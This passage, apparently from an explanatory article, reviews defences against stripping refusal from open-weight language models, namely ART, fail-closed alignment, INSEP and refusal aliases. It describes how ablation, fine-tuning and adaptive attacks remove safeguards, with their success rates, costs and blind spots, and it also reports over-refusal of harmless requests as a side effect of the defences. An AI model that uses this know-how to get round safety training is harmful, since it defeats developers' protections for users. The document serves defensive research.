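In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) instead simulate the attacker's permanent weight edit during training. At each step, their method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), computes a refusal direction for every layer and makes the edit that most raises the probability of harmful answers. It then computes the weight changes that would make those answers less likely in the edited model and applies them to the original.

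ART reduced the success rate of ablation from 93% to 49% in Gemma 3 1B and from 99% to 65% in Llama 3.1 8B. These rates are still high partly because Kuo and colleagues assume a persistent attacker. In their main tests of other defences, they tried up to 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any version produced a harmful answer. Ten versions chosen in advance achieved 85% of the full search's success rate on average.

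ART didn't help against fine-tuning, which succeeded 76.8% of the time on the ART-trained Llama and 76.6% on the original. Similarly, a defence designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model didn't help against ablation, which still succeeded on 93% of HarmBench requests. Another defence, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, gave some protection against both attacks. Combined with ART, it reduced fine-tuning's success rate to 43% and ablation's to 67%. But even without ART, it lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%.

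### Ten rounds of removal

ReFAT and ART remove one direction at a time, so a model could learn to refuse along a new direction and then depend on that one. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* tries to prevent this. Engineers call a system fail-closed if it defaults to denying access when a part breaks, like a door that stays locked in a power cut. The method trains a model in ten rounds, each with the same steps:

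1. Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model, using the gradient search that Wollschläger and colleagues developed.
2. Remove that direction, together with all those from earlier rounds, at every layer and token whenever the model processes a harmful prompt.
3. Train the model to refuse the harmful prompts anyway. On harmless prompts, remove nothing and penalise any departure from the original model's word probabilities.

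The directions can overlap, so subtracting each one separately would remove the shared part twice. The method therefore first finds perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same space. With these as the columns of a matrix Q, the new activation is

h′ = h − QQᵀh

Suppose the first two rounds produced the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). They span the first two axes, so removing their span from the activation (6, 2, 1) leaves (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the activation's projection onto each direction separately would give (−3.12, −2.16, 1), which still has large components along both directions.

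The researchers trained five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters in this way and tested them with six prompt attacks. The attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with about 28% against the original models. The method was least effective on Gemma 2 9B, where an attack that rearranges a request's words still succeeded 21.5% of the time.

These results don't show that separate directions are necessary. Latent adversarial training, an older method, searches for changes to the activations that make a model comply and trains the model to resist them, without trying to build separate directions. Its average was 2.1%, which was 0.44 points from the fail-closed models' average, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.051). The fail-closed models did answer more harmless requests, 88.5% compared with 77.6%.

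A simpler version of the fail-closed method removed only the newest direction in each round. On Gemma 2 2B, the four strongest attacks succeeded about five times as often against this version as against the full method. Their success rate was still below 10%, compared with 54.8% against the original model, so most of the protection against prompt-based attacks didn't depend on removing all the directions together.

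The two versions differed much more when the researchers removed directions from the finished models. In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions raised the share of harmful answers from 0% to only 1% with the full method, but from 0% to 97% with the simpler one. Both models had learned several directions that could cause refusal. In each, five of the ten made the model refuse more than a fifth of harmless requests when added, but only the one trained with the full method could still refuse without any of them. As the earlier examples of Models A and B illustrated, a direction can cause refusal without providing a backup for it.

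The last round had trained the model to withstand the removal of those ten directions, so the 1% shows only that refusal no longer depends on them. A new search of the finished model could find an eleventh. The last five directions also seem to play little part in ordinary refusals, since activations on harmful prompts had almost no component along them. The researchers suggest that refusal had moved into non-linear computations that the search couldn't detect, but the search may instead have missed linear directions that the model had started to use.

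The first five directions were active on harmful prompts, and the attacks lowered their activity unevenly. Two of the attacks reduced activity by 53–58% in the first two directions and by 25–45% in the next three. A prompt that weakens one direction may therefore leave others active enough for the model to refuse.

### Making the averages overlap

A developer can also try to deprive the attacker of a useful estimate of the refusal direction. The INSEP method of Brugere and colleagues trains a model so that activations on harmful and harmless requests overlap along the difference in means. It measures their separability at each layer as

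separability = (harmful mean − harmless mean)² ÷ (harmful variance + harmless variance)

The means and variances are measured along the estimated refusal direction. In the earlier three-number example, the means were 6.4 and 1.4. If each group had a variance of 1, the separability would be 25/2 = 12.5. Training that brought the means to 4.0 and 3.8 would reduce it to 0.04/2 = 0.02. Shrinking all the activations wouldn't lower this measure, because halving them would divide both the numerator and the denominator by four.

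At each training step, INSEP recomputes the direction and concentrates on the prompts that are easiest to tell apart. Other parts of the loss train the model to keep refusing and answering the same requests as before. INSEP also trains the model to refuse even when someone else has written an agreeable opening for its reply.

In a control experiment on Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary ablation gave the undefended model a harm score of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training without the separability term and with randomly chosen prompts lowered the score to 0.43, and the full method lowered it to 0.05. About half the protection therefore came from making the two groups overlap, and half from the rest of the training. This is good evidence that ablation depends partly on the position of the averages.

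INSEP didn't remove the linear encoding of harmfulness, however. Brugere and colleagues measured how often a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one in Llama 3.2 1B. INSEP lowered this rate from 99.7% to 48.8%, about chance, for scores along the difference in means. But a linear classifier that accounted for how much activations vary along each axis still ranked such pairs correctly 99.9% of the time.

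An example with two axes shows how both results can be true. Suppose the groups' averages differ by 0.1 on the first axis, where activations within each group vary by 0.01, and by 0.2 on the second, where they vary by 1. The difference in means points mostly along the second axis, where the variation is five times the gap, so the groups overlap heavily. A classifier that uses the first axis can separate them because the gap there is ten times the variation.

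Removing the direction that this better classifier used didn't stop refusal in the INSEP-trained model. The harm score was 0.04, compared with 0.40 after the same kind of edit to the undefended model. So the INSEP-trained model still encodes the difference between the two groups of prompts along a direction, but that direction doesn't control refusal. A defence can therefore weaken premise 2 while premise 1 remains true.

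*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) hides the signal without further training. The method edits the layers that write the refusal signal so that they write a small random vector instead, then adjusts later layers to respond to this vector as they did to the original. On Gemma 2 9B, the method raised a measure of refusal tendency after ablation from −16.0 to −1.3, still below the model's score of 7.1 before ablation. Accuracy on mathematical word problems fell from 56% to 34%. On Llama 3 8B, the gain was smaller (from 5.7 to 7.8), and maths accuracy fell by only 1.4 points.

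Truong points out that a developer must hide the signal before releasing the weights, because an attacker who already has the original model can edit that instead. The other defences here have the same limit.

### Safe scores from broken models

A model that produces gibberish gives no harmful answers, so a test that measures only harm will rate it as safe. Brugere and colleagues therefore ran seven defences, including their own, against five attacks on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edited the weights to remove refusal directions, and the last supplied an agreeable opening for the reply. They combined the results into one score:

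composite = (1 − harm) × (lowest of coherence, directness and willingness) × (share of MMLU score kept)

Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the question. Willingness is the share of harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse. The last factor can't exceed 1.

On Gemma 2 2B, for example, refusal aliases reduced the harm score to 0.007. But only 17% of replies addressed the question, and the model kept 49% of its MMLU score. Its composite score was therefore about 0.993 × 0.17 × 0.49 = 0.08, well below the undefended model's 0.66.

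The table shows averages across the models, and the last column uses the most effective attack against each model. Representation rerouting trains a model to turn harmful internal states into nonsense, while Booster is designed to resist harmful fine-tuning.

| Defence | Average harm | Composite, average attack | Composite, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
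| Latent adversarial training | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| ART | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Booster | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| No defence | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| ReFAT | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.23 |

Refusal aliases ranked second on harm but last on the average composite score. Latent adversarial training nearly eliminated harm in Llama 3.2 1B, but the model refused about 87% of harmless requests. INSEP had the best average composite score on all eight models, although its lead over ART was small on Mistral 7B (0.63 versus 0.61).

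ReFAT did worse than no defence on five of the eight models in this comparison, which is hard to reconcile with the large gains that Yu and colleagues reported. The two studies used different models and judges, and Brugere and colleagues retrained every defence themselves, so their version of ReFAT may differ from the original. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* leaves ReFAT out of its comparison because the published results could not be reliably reproduced and no official implementation was found. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the original figures are weak evidence of what another developer would get.

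The comparison may also favour INSEP, since its designers ran the tests and used default settings for every defence. When they tried 100 settings for each of five methods on Qwen2.5 7B, the best composite score rose from 0.46 to 0.76 for representation rerouting and from 0.42 to 0.74 for refusal aliases. Both remained below INSEP's default score of 0.86, but with gains this large, the ranking of the other defences depends heavily on tuning.

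Most of these methods also make models refuse more harmless requests. With ART, Gemma 3 1B refused 11% of harmless instructions, up from 0%. After fail-closed training, Llama 2 7B answered 46% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 72%, while Llama 3 8B still answered 92%.

### Attackers who adapt

Once developers release a model's weights, they can no longer change the defence in that release, and attackers can study it for as long as they like. Testing a defended model only with attacks designed for undefended ones therefore tends to overstate its security. In the fail-closed experiments, three of the six prompt attacks ran a new search for prompts against each defended model. The other three used fixed templates or transformations.

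Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP against several attacks adapted to it. Estimating the refusal direction from prompts unlike those in the defence's training data achieved little on Llama 3.2 1B, with a harm score of 0.03 compared with 0.49 on the undefended model. Looking for the direction at five token positions instead of one worked better, raising the worst harm score from about 0.15 to 0.33, though the undefended model scored about 0.80 under the same attack. Training INSEP at all five positions lowered the score to 0.13 but took more than three times as many steps.

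An automated search over ablation settings was the strongest attack on every undefended model, with an average harm score of 0.82 compared with 0.46 for ordinary ablation. It took 4 to 21 times as long as ordinary ablation. Arditi and colleagues estimated that ordinary ablation of a 70-billion-parameter model costs up to $5, so if cost rises in proportion to running time, the search would cost up to about $105. Against INSEP, the same search scored 0.08. Removing several local directions scored slightly higher, at 0.11, which fits the idea that INSEP protects mainly against attacks based on the difference between two averages.

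The researchers didn't test an attacker who uses gradients to find a new refusal direction in the defended model. This gap matters because gradient search doesn't need the averages to be far apart. The researchers also know of no weight edit that estimates refusal non-linearly. If INSEP or fail-closed training has moved refusal into non-linear computations, nobody yet knows how hard it would be to remove once attackers look for it.

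For these reasons, Brugere and colleagues claim only that INSEP makes attacks that estimate a direction harder. That matters little to an attacker willing to fine-tune the model, since INSEP gave almost no protection against fine-tuning in their comparison on Llama 3.2 1B.

### Using the direction for defence

A direction that makes refusal easy to remove also makes it easy to strengthen. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, compute the difference in means from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then change each weight matrix that writes to the residual stream:

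new weights = old weights + α ŝ w̄ᵀ

Here ŝ is the refusal direction, α sets the strength of the edit, and w̄ is the average of the matrix's rows. Multiplying w̄ by an input gives the average of the numbers in the matrix's output. If that average is 0.02 and α is 5, the edit adds 0.1 along the refusal direction. A negative average would reverse the edit's direction, so the method depends on the average usually being positive.

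The edit made all nine chat models tested refuse more harmful requests. The largest gain was in Yi 6B, where the refusal rate rose from 81.3% to 99.5%. The edit also helped against requests that hide their purpose, cutting the attack success rate on one such set from 90.7% to 36.7% in Qwen2.5 7B. Most models still answered nearly all harmless requests, but the smallest, Qwen2.5 0.5B, answered 91.4%, down from 98.6%.

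The same edit restored some refusals in models that other developers had trained to comply with almost anything. These models refused too rarely for the researchers to measure a clear refusal direction, so they used a system prompt to tell the model to reject harmful requests during measurement, then removed it. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the edit raised safe responses to harmful requests from 50% to 86%. When the researchers measured the direction without the system prompt, the edit lowered safe responses from 50% to 34%.

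Strengthening the refusal signal can help a company that hosts its own model, since users can't edit the weights. It does little to protect open-weight models, because an attacker can still ablate the direction.

Developers can also use linear structure to detect harmful requests. The classifier that was right 99.9% of the time on the INSEP-trained model shows that hiding the refusal direction needn't prevent detection. But that test used prompts from the same collections as the classifier's training data, and the probes in *False Sense of Security* scored similarly well before failing on other datasets. Brugere and colleagues found that their classifier's direction already separated the two groups of prompts at the undefended model's first layer, so the direction probably tracks the prompts' content more than any judgement of harm.

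Attackers may also learn to evade a detector. Brugere and colleagues cite earlier research in which activations changed enough to do this while the model behaved as before. A detector is useful only where the developer runs the model.
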